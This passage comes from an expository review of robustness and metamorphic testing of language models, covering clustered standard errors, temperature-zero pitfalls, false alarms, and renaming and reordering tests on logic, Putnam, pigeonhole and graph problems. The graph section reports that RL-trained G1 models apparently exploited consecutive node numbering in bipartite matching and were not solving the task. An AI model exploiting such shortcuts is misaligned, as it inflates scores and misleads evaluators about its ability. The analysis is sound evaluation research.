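where m is the number of answers per group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 182 independent ones. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.3.

To compare changed and unchanged prompts, the tester can compute the difference in accuracy for each source instance, then the standard error of those 100 differences. Alternatively, the tester can draw source instances at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each one together, and see how much the result varies between draws. The software library *evalci* (2026) and Song and colleagues both resample whole groups in this way.

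### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the problem

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Many testers use temperature zero to rule out chance as the cause of a changed answer. Repeated requests can still produce different outputs, as studies cited in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) found, but the outputs usually vary much less than at higher temperatures.

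Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.501 and "no" 0.499. At temperature zero, it answers "yes" every time the tester repeats the prompt. Then the tester renames a variable, the probabilities shift by 0.002, and the answer becomes "no". An extra comma might have had the same effect. But because the answer never varied when the prompt was repeated, the tester may wrongly conclude that the model depends on variable names, when the two answers were almost equally likely from the start.

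Close decisions of this kind are common among the answers that change. Ok and colleagues took each model's most probable option as its answer, so chance played no part in the choice. They compared questions whose answers changed with the order against questions whose answers didn't. In about 85 percent of such pairs, the model's two leading options were closer in probability on the question whose answer changed. The imitations of Jev also return their most probable option, so the fact that they almost always repeat their answers shows that the edits caused the changes, but not that the models are particularly sensitive to order.

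Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the models allowed it, and concluded that violations reflected defects in reasoning rather than random variation. A temperature of zero rules out random choices between tokens, but it doesn't show whether any other edit would have changed the same answers.

To tell whether a particular kind of edit affects a model's answers more than other edits do, the tester needs a control, a harmless edit of about the same size. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent, so the first figure on its own is not good evidence of gender bias.

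Another experiment tested four kinds of edits to 100 patient descriptions on two Llama models, with three questions about each description, for 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the edit's effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, but in 12 of those 14 it did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. As the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5 to 60 percent, the smaller model's rate of changed answers to one question rose from 6 to 14 percent.

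The method can detect strong effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed 87 percent of its answers. Weak effects are harder to rule out with only 100 descriptions, especially since the paraphrases used as a control may accidentally change the meaning and make the control too demanding.

A violation still proves an error, whatever caused the answer to change. The control matters when the tester wants to name the cause, such as a reliance on familiar names. Where the model's probabilities are available, it helps to compare them directly. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves the answer unchanged, but it is a much larger effect than a fall from 0.501 to 0.499, which changes the answer. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on probabilities detected moderate effects that counts of changed answers usually missed.

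### How many violations are genuine

All these calculations assume that the relation is valid, which it often isn't in ordinary language. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, decided whether one sentence follows from another, rated the sentiment of a text and identified how two people or things are related. In 561,267 tests, the violation rate averaged 18 percent, ranging from 0 to 80 percent for individual relations. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, 14 percent.

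The authors then inspected 967 violations by hand, up to three from each combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62 percent to be genuine. (The paper's introduction gives the number as 937, but 967 fits the sampling method.) Each combination counted about equally regardless of how many violations it had produced, so the genuine share of all violations may be different. If it were also 62 percent, the genuine violation rate would be about 11 percent, and the bound on the average error rate would fall from 9 to under 6 percent.

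The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. One relation introduces a spelling mistake, which should not change the answer, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms arose when the test program compared answers. It used a similarity score to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, and it sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying that the passage gives no answer. It also reported a violation when a model described Charles II first as the son and then as the successor of Charles I, although both are true.

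Changing the logical formula before writing the English appears to avoid most of this, since Zhou and colleagues found only 5 false alarms among 360 violations in one experiment (see the next section).

Cho and colleagues had answer keys for the source instances, so they could also count the errors that the relations did not detect. The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
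|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in 37 percent of tests, and the metamorphic relations flagged only about a quarter of these. The rest, 27 percent of all tests, passed despite the wrong answer. Some of these passes are artefacts, because the answer key for relations between people and things lists one right answer where several may be true. But even when the models only had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, 23 percent of tests passed with a wrong source answer. The metamorphic relations also flagged the 11 percent of tests in the lower left, where the source answer was right and a conventional test would have found nothing.

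To check for random variation, Cho and colleagues repeated the 99,099 tests that had shown a violation until each had run ten times. The violation occurred every time in 28 percent of these tests and in most runs in 62 percent. They conclude that random variation is not a major concern, which seems too optimistic. The other 72 percent passed at least once, and because they repeated only the failures, it is unknown how many of the passing tests would have failed on another run. They also didn't compare two runs of the same unchanged prompt.

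Repeating the test doesn't separate genuine violations from false alarms either. Among the inspected cases, 21 percent of the genuine violations recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46 percent of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation. This makes sense because a bad transformation changes the question, as in one about the "apitpul" of Chile, and the model reads the same altered question in every run.

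False alarms matter less if the tester only tracks changes over time. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, suggests that developers choose five to ten relations for their own system, run them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watch for a rise in the violation rate. If the test instances stay the same, faulty transformations should cause roughly the same number of false alarms each time, so a rise would still be informative.

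### Reworded science problems and an unchanged prompt

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 19 problems from physics, chemistry, economics and other fields. Each model only had to solve a problem from a single prompt, although the researchers call the models agents. Every problem appeared in eight forms, the unchanged original and seven variants: paraphrased, with its facts reordered, expanded, shortened, framed as an academic exercise, framed as a business task, and with a contrasting scenario added.

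One study scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution. A program converted both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured their similarity by the angle between them. A solution counted as stable if rewording the problem changed its score by less than 0.05.

| Model | Mean score | Stable answers | Mean absolute change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
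| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 67.1% | 0.107 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% | 0.143 |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models within a family are less robust. The two Qwen models fit this pattern, but the larger gpt-oss model is more stable than the smaller one on both measures, and the larger Hermes model is more stable on one measure and less stable on the other. The contrasting scenario lowered every model's average score by 0.088 to 0.449, but the researchers say this change doesn't strictly preserve the meaning, so a different answer isn't necessarily a violation.

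The unchanged prompt was supposed to show how much the scores vary by chance. But each model ran only once on each form of each problem, at a temperature of 0.7, and neither measure of stability subtracts the chance variation. The unchanged prompt also seems to count towards the stability rate, since all seven percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 152 (19 problems times eight forms). The results therefore don't show how much of the instability comes from the rewording.

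The scores also don't measure whether an answer is right, because a solution with a wrong final number can closely resemble the reference, and a correct solution by another method may not. The 1,024-token limit on responses may have cut off answers from models that reason at length. With 19 problems, each accounts for more than five percentage points in each condition. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals, including clustered ones, are unreliable for data sets this small.

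## Logic and mathematics problems after renaming and reordering

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested six language models on logic questions whose formulas they had changed and then translated into English. The models had to say whether a conclusion follows from some premises, answering "True", "False" or "Unknown".

### Twenty relations in four groups

The relations come from first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "every" and "some". Suppose the premises are that all social media applications have chat or video features, and that TikTok is a social media application. The conclusion is that TikTok has chat or video features. The answer is "True" and stays "True" after every change in the table.

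| Group | Relations | Example | Pairs tested | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 10 | Rewrite the first premise as "every application either isn't a social media application or has chat or video features" | 1,091 | 24.8% |
| Symbols | 2 | Replace TikTok with "object a" and each property with a letter | 400 | 33.1% |
| Premises | 5 | State the two premises in the opposite order | 1,000 | 16.3% |
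| Conclusions | 3 | Add "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion | 600 | 33.8% |

Other formula relations move a "not" inwards, so that "not both" becomes "at least one is not". Premise relations can also repeat a premise, add an irrelevant one, join two with "and", or split one in two. Conclusion relations add a false statement with "or", add a true one with "and", or negate the conclusion twice.

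Zhou and colleagues applied these relations to problems from three benchmarks, FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA. This produced 76,298 pairs, from which they drew up to 200 for each relation. One relation had no suitable problems, so the final 3,091 pairs test 19 of the 20. In a later paper about their software, they report that 2,673 of these pairs come from FOLIO and only 93 from LogicNLI, so the results mostly reflect FOLIO.

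The next table divides each model's pairs into four outcomes. The last two outcomes add up to the violation rate.

| Model | Released | Right both times | Same wrong answer twice | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then a different answer | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 56.84% | 16.40% | 16.50% | 10.26% | 26.76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60.97% | 18.19% | 12.56% | 8.28% | 20.84% |
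| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 52.38% | 22.19% | 13.01% | 12.42% | 25.43% |
| DeepSeek Chat | varies | 55.65% | 19.64% | 14.27% | 10.45% | 24.72% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 56.20% | 21.74% | 13.17% | 8.89% | 22.06% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | varies | 56.71% | 13.85% | 15.72% | 13.72% | 29.44% |

(The two DeepSeek names refer to whichever version the company is serving at the time, so they have no single release date.)

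All six models had their lowest violation rates on the premise relations. Results for individual relations varied more. For example, adding a false statement to the conclusion made DeepSeek Reasoner change its answer in 53 percent of pairs, compared with 23.5 percent for o4-mini.

### Losses and two-way flips

GPT-5.2 answered 73.34 percent of the source instances correctly. It violated the metamorphic relation in 827 pairs. In 510 of these, it answered the source instance correctly but the transformed one incorrectly. In the other 317, it answered the source instance incorrectly.

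There are three possible answers, so the follow-up answer in each of those 317 pairs may be the right one or the other wrong one. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many were right. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the follow-up instances is therefore between 56.84 and 67.10 percent, a drop of 6.24 to 16.50 points.

Even the smallest of these losses is hard to explain by chance. With 510 losses and at most 317 gains, the difference is 6.7 standard errors if the pairs are independent. They aren't fully independent, because many share a source problem, but even if this tripled the variance, the difference would be nearly four standard errors. The transformations made the problems harder for GPT-5.2 overall.

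Most of the violations could still be flips in both directions. If rewriting had no effect on how likely the model was to solve each problem, losses and gains would balance on average. At most 10.26 points of the losses have a matching gain, so two-way flips can account for up to 20.52 of the 26.76 points. For Llama 3.3, the smallest possible loss of accuracy is 0.59 points, and nearly all its violations could be two-way flips.

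Two-way flips may be random, but they can also occur because a transformation helps with some problems and hurts with others, for example by removing a misleading name from one puzzle and a helpful name from another. Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues report none. They describe right-then-wrong pairs as hidden defects, but GPT-5.2's 16.50 percent doesn't measure how much the transformations harmed its performance.

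### Prompts with reasoning and examples

The figures above come from prompts with an instruction to reason step by step but no worked examples. Zhou and colleagues also tried three other kinds of prompt. Adding worked examples raised the share of pairs with two right answers for all six models, by between 3 and 13 points. GPT-5.2's violation rate fell from 26.8 to 18.6 percent and DeepSeek Reasoner's from 29.4 to 20.5 percent, but DeepSeek Chat's rose from 24.7 to 26.0 percent.

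Changes in the violation rate alone can be misleading here. DeepSeek Reasoner's violation rate rose from 20.7 to 29.4 percent when it was prompted to reason step by step instead of answering directly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives errors more opportunities to spread. But the model also got both answers right more often (56.7 percent of pairs, up from 49.9), and the share of pairs with the same wrong answer twice fell from 29.4 to 13.9 percent. The model seems to have gone from consistently failing many problems to solving them some of the time.

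With examples and reasoning, o4-mini got both answers right in 67.6 percent of pairs, 11 points more than before, but its violation rate stayed at about 22 percent. The examples may have shown the models when to answer "Unknown", though the experiment doesn't test this.

### An audit and a false alarm it missed

Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the 4,613 violations. GPT-5.4 first compared each follow-up text with the formula it was supposed to express and flagged 54 as doubtful. People then examined those 54 and found that the English had changed the meaning in 4. The program that reads the model's answer caused one more false alarm, bringing the total to 5 of 360, or 1.4 percent.

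This is far below the 38 percent that Cho and colleagues found for relations that edit English directly. But the audit could only catch errors made in translating the formula into the new text. If the benchmark's original English doesn't match its formula, the follow-up text can express the formula perfectly and still pose a different question from the original.

This seems to have happened in the example Zhou and colleagues use to illustrate renaming. In the source problem, a text summarization model is trained with machine learning algorithms, and the other premises rule out every kind except supervised learning. The conclusion that supervised learning is used to train the model is therefore true. However, the benchmark's formula for the first premise means only that if an algorithm trained the model, it is a machine learning algorithm, which would hold even if no algorithm had trained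 the model.

After renaming, all five premises have the form "for all x, if …", and the conclusion says that a certain x exists. The language model answered "Unknown" because nothing in the premises guarantees that this x exists. The answer is correct, but Zhou and colleagues count it as a failure caused by the loss of meaningful names. The true share of false alarms is therefore probably higher than 1.4 percent, though the audit can't show by how much.

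### Rival explanations for sensitivity to names

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the symbol relations that models depend on particular words instead of a problem's logical structure. At least two other causes would produce similar numbers.

One way renaming can affect a model's answers is by removing cues to real-world knowledge. A problem in their paper gives the premises that Lawton Park is a neighborhood in Seattle and that Tom is a citizen of Lawton Park, and the conclusion that Tom is a citizen of Washington. The expected answer is "Unknown", because no premise places Seattle in Washington. A model may answer "True" by relying on outside knowledge of American geography. Replacing the names with meaningless ones removes that cue, so the answer may change from wrong to right. In other problems, familiar facts may supply a step that the model would otherwise have to derive, so renaming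 makes the problem harder. A model that uses outside facts breaks the rules of the task, but it may still be able to follow the logic.

The other explanation is odd wording. One renamed premise contains the phrase "it is not the case that x bears relation Pre3 to labeledData", which would slow down most human readers too. The software translates only the statements that a relation has changed and leaves the rest in their original English. Across three of the relations, the violation rate rose with the amount of translated text. It was 14.8 percent for reordering the premises, which leaves every sentence as it was; 22.2 percent for joining two premises with "and", which requires a newly translated sentence; and 34.0 percent for renaming a property, which changes every sentence that mentions it.

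A formula relation that renames only a variable, so that "for every x" becomes "for every y", gives a more direct hint. The change would not show in natural English, yet the models violated the relation in 35.6 percent of cases. This is weak evidence because there were only 22 pairs, all from formulas complicated enough to need the change. A better control would compare the renamed version with the unrenamed formula translated into the same stilted English.

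Invented words in ordinary sentences can also test the explanations. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) describe people standing in a line and ask whether one is in front of another. The same puzzle works with any relation that puts things in order, so they tried 31 pairs of words. With "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than", Qwen3.5-27B (early 2026) got 87.1 percent right, about the same as its average for familiar comparisons such as "taller than". With "vorpward of" and "morpward of", it did little better than guessing on reworded puzzles, even though the prompt stated that one was the reverse of the other. The other models also failed with these words.

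So unfamiliar words don't necessarily cause trouble. "More" and "less" show how the two zorbic relations are connected, but the invented directions give no such clue, and the models apparently couldn't use the stated rule instead.

Accuracy can also fall when the new words are familiar. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 (April 2025) fell from 93.1 to 70.9 percent and answered "yes" to 78 percent of the questions, although half of the correct answers were "no". Qwen3.5-27B improved from 81.4 to 86.2 percent. Loss of world knowledge can't explain either change, since the people in the puzzles are fictional, and neither wording is odd. The models seem to rely on particular words, but which words help depends on the model.

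### Reordering compared with an unchanged prompt

In an October 2026 study, Jiang and Zhai also measured the baseline missing from the earlier experiment. Each puzzle lists, in random order, who stands directly in front of whom in a line of 4 to 1,024 people. A reworded puzzle says "Bob is behind Amy" instead of "Amy is in front of Bob". The table shows how often two models changed their answer. Neither model reasoned at length before answering (Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5, from August 2025, at its lowest reasoning setting).

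| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt again | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Statements in a new order | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Every statement reworded, same order | 19.8% | 18.6% |
| Every statement reworded, new order | 20.3% | 18.8% |

Reordering added only about 3 or 4 points to the baseline, while rewording added 12 to 16. Rewording also lowered accuracy by 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 13 for GPT-5, compared with resending the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that models handle reordered premises better than new wording.

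The baseline can be much higher. On lines of up to 256 people, GPT-5-mini (August 2025) changed 21.1 percent of its answers when it received the same prompt twice, and 31.5 percent when the second prompt was reworded. These numbers don't apply directly to the six models in the logic experiment, because Jiang and Zhai used the providers' default settings, which allow more randomness, while Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could.

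Longer reasoning removed nearly all of these errors in a newer model, GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Jiang and Zhai tested it at four reasoning settings, with 200 pairs for each length of line.

| Reasoning setting | Right, original wording | Right, reworded | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

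With 2,048 people in the line, accuracy at the high setting was still 94 percent on the original puzzles but only 65 percent on the reworded ones. The length of the line may not be the cause of this gap, because Jiang and Zhai used a different method to choose which statements to reword at this size.

The puzzles also have a shortcut, because each question is about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in just one statement. If Amy is one of the two and her statement puts her in front of somebody, she is at the front. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model followed a chain of a thousand comparisons, and a wrong one may come from misreading a single sentence.

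*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines models that apply a series of numerical rules. It finds that models can reason successfully and give the same answer regardless of the order of the rules, even when their internal activity depends on that order.

### Pigeonhole formulas with new labels

World knowledge and awkward English cannot affect the result if the model is given only a formula. In July 2026, Verma tested two models on formulas that encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. This is impossible, so the right answer is always "unsatisfiable". For n = 3, the formula has 12 variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole. Four clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and 18 more prevent sharing.

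For each n from 3 to 7, Verma wrote the formula once in its standard order and then made 15 versions with the variables renamed and the clauses and literals shuffled. Verma tested Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025), both at temperature zero.

| Model | Standard formulas right | Altered versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 75 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 75 |

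Llama 3.3's accuracy fell by 87 to 100 percentage points at every size. Llama 4 improved at n = 3, where it solved 5 of the 15 altered versions, and failed everything else.

The obvious explanation for Llama 3.3 is that it recognized a textbook example and remembered the answer. Verma tested this with 48 formulas that resemble the pigeonhole formula but can be satisfied. If the model relied on recognition, it should often call them unsatisfiable. Llama 3.3 did so for 18.8 percent of them, compared with 2.1 percent of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. For Llama 4 the difference was only 2.1 points. (A later section covers pairs of similar formulas with opposite answers.)

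Verma planned to accept recognition as a general explanation only if the difference reached 25 points in at least two of five models. Only two models completed the test and neither came close, so Verma concludes that the way a formula is written can strongly affect one model, but that the effect doesn't follow a common rule across models.

That caution seems right. Llama 3.3's results suggest some recognition, but it also answered most of the lookalikes correctly, so it wasn't calling every formula that resembled the pigeonhole problem "unsatisfiable". Both models also got the same low score on the altered versions. In Verma's main experiment, they did far better on satisfiable formulas than on most unsatisfiable ones, so perhaps both tend to answer "satisfiable" by default, and only the standard pigeonhole formula led Llama 3.3 to do otherwise.

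Verma changed the names and the order together, so the results can't show which change mattered. The 75 altered versions come from just five formulas. Even if accuracy falls on all five, a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, gives p = 0.0625.

### Competition problems with new variable names

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) applies renaming to much harder mathematics. Its benchmark, PutnamGAP, contains all 1,051 problems set in the Putnam Competition, an American university contest, from 1938 to 2024. Each problem has four renamed versions and one in which the setting or the numbers change.

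In a problem about the volume of a buoy, for example, the radius r becomes "radius" in the descriptive version and "monument" in the version with unrelated words. The misleading version calls the volume "surfacearea", and the garbled version replaces r with "qzxwvtnp". The 18 models range from GPT-4o (May 2024) to Grok 4 (July 2025). The table shows three of the stronger models, with changes in percentage points.

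| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | New setting or numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 51.5% | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 78.4% | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 26.5% | −3.5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −12.7 |

The abstract of *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* mentions only o3's 4.7-point loss, the largest of its four. Renaming alone didn't hurt o3, which scored slightly higher with descriptive names. Garbled names may hurt because they no longer indicate what each quantity is, but long meaningless strings are also easier to miscopy over several pages of algebra. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

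Hao and colleagues also take the problems that a model solved in their original form and calculate the share it failed after a change. For descriptive names, that share was 30 percent across all models. Since the models solved 28 percent of the originals on average, they lost about 8.5 percentage points this way. Average accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, so the models must have gained nearly 8 points on problems they had first failed. As in the logic experiment, gains offset most of the losses.

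One of their follow-up experiments gives an idea of how much of this is due to chance. They took problems that a model had solved in their original form but failed after renaming, and gave it the renamed versions again. Four models solved between 23 and 27 percent of them on the second attempt without help, and between 35 and 44 percent when the prompt included the opening of an expert's solution.

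For problems with a new setting or new numbers, the expert's opening raised the success rate from 16 to 23 percent, which isn't a statistically significant increase. Hao and colleagues infer that such failures are harder to repair. But the opening changed the outcome in only 21 cases, compared with 118 for renaming, so the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

### Why new numbers can make a problem harder

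Changing the names in a problem doesn't affect the mathematics, but changing a number can make the problem harder to solve. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3, which many students can find by inspection. If the 6 becomes a 5, the solutions are (5 ± √5)/2, and finding them takes the quadratic formula. A lower score on the second equation wouldn't show that a student had memorized the answer to the first.

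Hao and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping the proof plan the same, but their example shows how difficult that is. In the original problem, the buoy has two cones, and the best ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. The new version has one cone and a different rule about which surfaces to paint. The steps are the same until the end, where the solver must find the root of a cubic equation, about 1.552.

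To check how common this is, they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) compare the difficulty of all 1,051 pairs without telling it which problem was the original. It judged 487 of the new versions harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. The average accuracy of the 18 models fell from 28.3 to 18.3 percent over all the problems, and from 21.5 to 18.1 percent on the 537 pairs judged about equally difficult.

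The models already did worse on these 537 problems, so their accuracy had less room to fall. But even in proportion to the original score, the loss is less than half as large, 16 percent instead of 35. On the same problems, the worst kind of renaming lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, so the gap between new names and new settings shrinks to 1.4 points. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of current models in advanced mathematics is carrying a proof plan into a new setting. Their evidence is much weaker once difficulty is taken into account, and a language model judged the difficulty.

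They also tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), on a sample of 100 problems. Its accuracy fell by 3.5 points with descriptive names, 11.8 with garbled ones and 23.7 with a new setting or new numbers. The loss with garbled names has a p-value of 0.021, but it is the largest loss in four renaming tests and would not be significant after the usual correction for four comparisons. The evidence for the 23.7-point loss is much clearer, with 24 problems going from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. Three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave similar losses, between 19.5 and 26.4 points, so an unlucky run can't explain them. A difference in difficulty could still explain them, because the sample includes problems whose new versions are harder.

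## Graph problems after relabelling

The numbers on a graph's nodes seldom mean anything, unlike variable names in a mathematics problem, which can hint at what the variables stand for. A model that works from the edges should therefore do equally well with any numbering. Some models still do worse on renumbered graphs, and in one published dataset this was partly because of how the original graphs were numbered.

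### From a graph to a text

A graph consists of a set of nodes and a set of edges, neither of which has an order. To present a graph to a language model as text, someone has to name the nodes and list the edges in some order. For a graph with 10 nodes and 15 edges, there are 10! ways to number the nodes, 15! ways to order the edges, and 2¹⁵ ways to choose which end of each edge comes first, so up to 1.6·10²³ different edge lists describe the same graph.

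A graph neural network doesn't depend on these choices. It stores some values hᵢ for every node i, and in each round it updates them from the values of the node's neighbours:

new hᵢ = φ(hᵢ, sum of hⱼ over all neighbours j of i)

The learned function φ is the same for every node, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so renumbering the nodes only renumbers the results. For a question about the whole graph, the network can add up the values of all the nodes, and renumbering doesn't change that total. But if every node starts with the same value, the network can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours.

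A language model processes each token according to its position, and the tokens "1" and "2" also appear in many other texts it was trained on. Herbst and colleagues point out that a large enough model could learn to ignore how the nodes are numbered, but nothing in its design forces it to. It may instead learn regularities in how the training graphs were written.

They divide a graph's written form into three parts. The table shows two ways to write each part for a path of three nodes.

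| Part | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Node labels | (1, 2), (2, 3) | (1, 3), (2, 3) |
| Edge encoding | (1, 2), (2, 3) | Node 1: 2. Node 2: 1, 3. Node 3: 2. |
| Text format | (1, 2), (2, 3) | {"edges": [[1, 2], [2, 3]]} |

Edge encoding covers the data structure and the order of its entries. The structure can be an edge list, an adjacency list (each node followed by its neighbours, as in the table) or an adjacency matrix. This choice affects how much work a sound procedure must do. A graph with 19 nodes and 33 edges takes 33 pairs as an edge list but 361 entries as a matrix. The text format ideally changes only the punctuation, but it can make the text longer or split it into different tokens.

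An earlier section explained that new labels on a sorted list add no work. That assumes the old labels weren't special, but for at least one task they were.

### Erdős and G1

*G1* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset called Erdős and a family of models trained on it. The dataset has 50 tasks, from counting nodes to the travelling salesman problem, with 2,000 training questions per task and 5,000 test questions in total. Its graphs are 5- to 35-node pieces of real networks, written as edge lists, and a standard software library computes the answers.

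The G1 models are versions of Qwen2.5 (2024) with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues warmed them up on about 4,500 worked solutions, then trained them for 300 steps of RLVR on Erdős. Average test accuracy rose from 22.7 to 59.8 percent for the smaller model and from 32.1 to 66.2 percent for the larger one, G1-7B.

Guo and colleagues also report that the training carries over to other ways of writing a graph. On GraphArena, a benchmark that uses people's names for the nodes, G1-7B scored 41.1 percent and the original Qwen model 28.8 percent, so the training still helped. Nobody tested G1-7B on the same graphs with numbered nodes, so it is unknown whether it would have done better on them.

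Herbst and colleagues made that kind of comparison. For 49 of the 50 tasks, they gave each of 100 graphs ten random relabellings, sorting the edges again each time. They tested the two G1 models, the two Qwen models that G1 started from, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters (August 2025), all at temperature zero. The study analysed more than 1.5 million answers, including those from its tests of edge encodings and text formats.

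Relabelling clearly lowered accuracy on some tasks, and the losses were larger for the G1 models than for the Qwen models.

### Two sides with consecutive numbers

Bipartite matching is the most instructive case. A bipartite graph has two groups of nodes, such as applicants and jobs, and every edge joins a node in one group to a node in the other. A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes, so each applicant gets at most one job. The task is to find a matching with as many edges as possible.

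One example prompt in Erdős has four nodes and the edges (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 3) and (2, 4). The sides are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the stored answer is (1, 3), (2, 4). Herbst and colleagues found that the nodes on each side always had consecutive numbers in this task, so a graph with n nodes, x of them on the first side, had the sides {1, …, x} and {x + 1, …, n}.

A solver would normally have to work out the sides by following edges through the graph. When the nodes are numbered consecutively, it can read the sides off the list. Every pair in the example starts with a node from the first side and ends with one from the second. A model could go through the first side in order and give each node an unused partner, or just guess that the first nodes of the two sides go together.

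Swapping the labels 2 and 3 and sorting the edges gives (1, 2), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 4). The sides are now {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The guess that worked before, (1, 3) and (2, 4), fails because neither pair is an edge of the new graph. The stored answer becomes (1, 2), (3, 4).

In larger bipartite graphs, a random relabelling almost never leaves each side with consecutive labels. For a connected graph with five nodes on each side, only 1 relabelling in 126 does.

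Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, so fine-tuning could teach the model to rely on the consecutive numbering of each side. In Guo and colleagues' tests, accuracy on this task was 12 percent for the original 7-billion-parameter model and 87 percent for G1-7B. The test graphs had the same numbering pattern as the training graphs, so the model could have improved either by learning to find matchings or by learning to use the numbering. Accuracy fell when Herbst and colleagues shuffled the labels.

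Guo and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions and final answers without the reasoning in between, and it reached 76 percent on matching. This result fits this explanation and suggests that much of the task takes little explicit reasoning. It doesn't prove that the model used the numbering, since small matchings may be easy to find in one step.

The relabelling test thus revealed a regularity in the generator and a policy's apparent dependence on it, even though the stored answers were right. (The section on generators describes a more general test for labels that give away answers.)

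### Reasons for caution about the matching result

The fall in accuracy may be partly due to extra searching, not just a lost shortcut. When the nodes on each side are numbered consecutively, a sorted edge list puts all the possible partners of each first-side node together. After relabelling, some of these partners appear under other nodes. In the small example, node 3 can go with 2 or 4, but the edge to 2 now appears as (2, 3). Even a model with a sound method therefore has more searching to do.

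Results with the original labels also suggest that the arrangement of the edge list matters. The table shows accuracy on the matching task when Herbst and colleagues changed only that arrangement. Shuffling means putting the edges in random order and reversing some pairs, so that (6, 9) may become (9, 6).

| Edge list | G1-3B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| As in Erdős | 79% | 96% |
| Sorted | 73% | 94% |
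| Shuffled | 15% | 70% |

The sides still have consecutive numbers in the shuffled lists, so a model could still have identified them from the numbers alone. G1-3B evidently needed more than that. gpt-oss-120b was not fine-tuned on Erdős, so such training cannot explain its drop in performance. Perhaps the original arrangement makes the task easier for any model, or perhaps the verifier rejects correct edges written backwards, which would make the model look weaker than it is. Marking the same answers again with each pair reversed would show whether the verifier is at fault.

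The first two rows matter because Erdős generally lists edges in the order a search from node 1 finds them, rather than sorting them. The relabelled and sorted graphs therefore differ from the originals in both labels and edge order. Sorting alone usually made little difference, but it may account for a few points in individual tasks.

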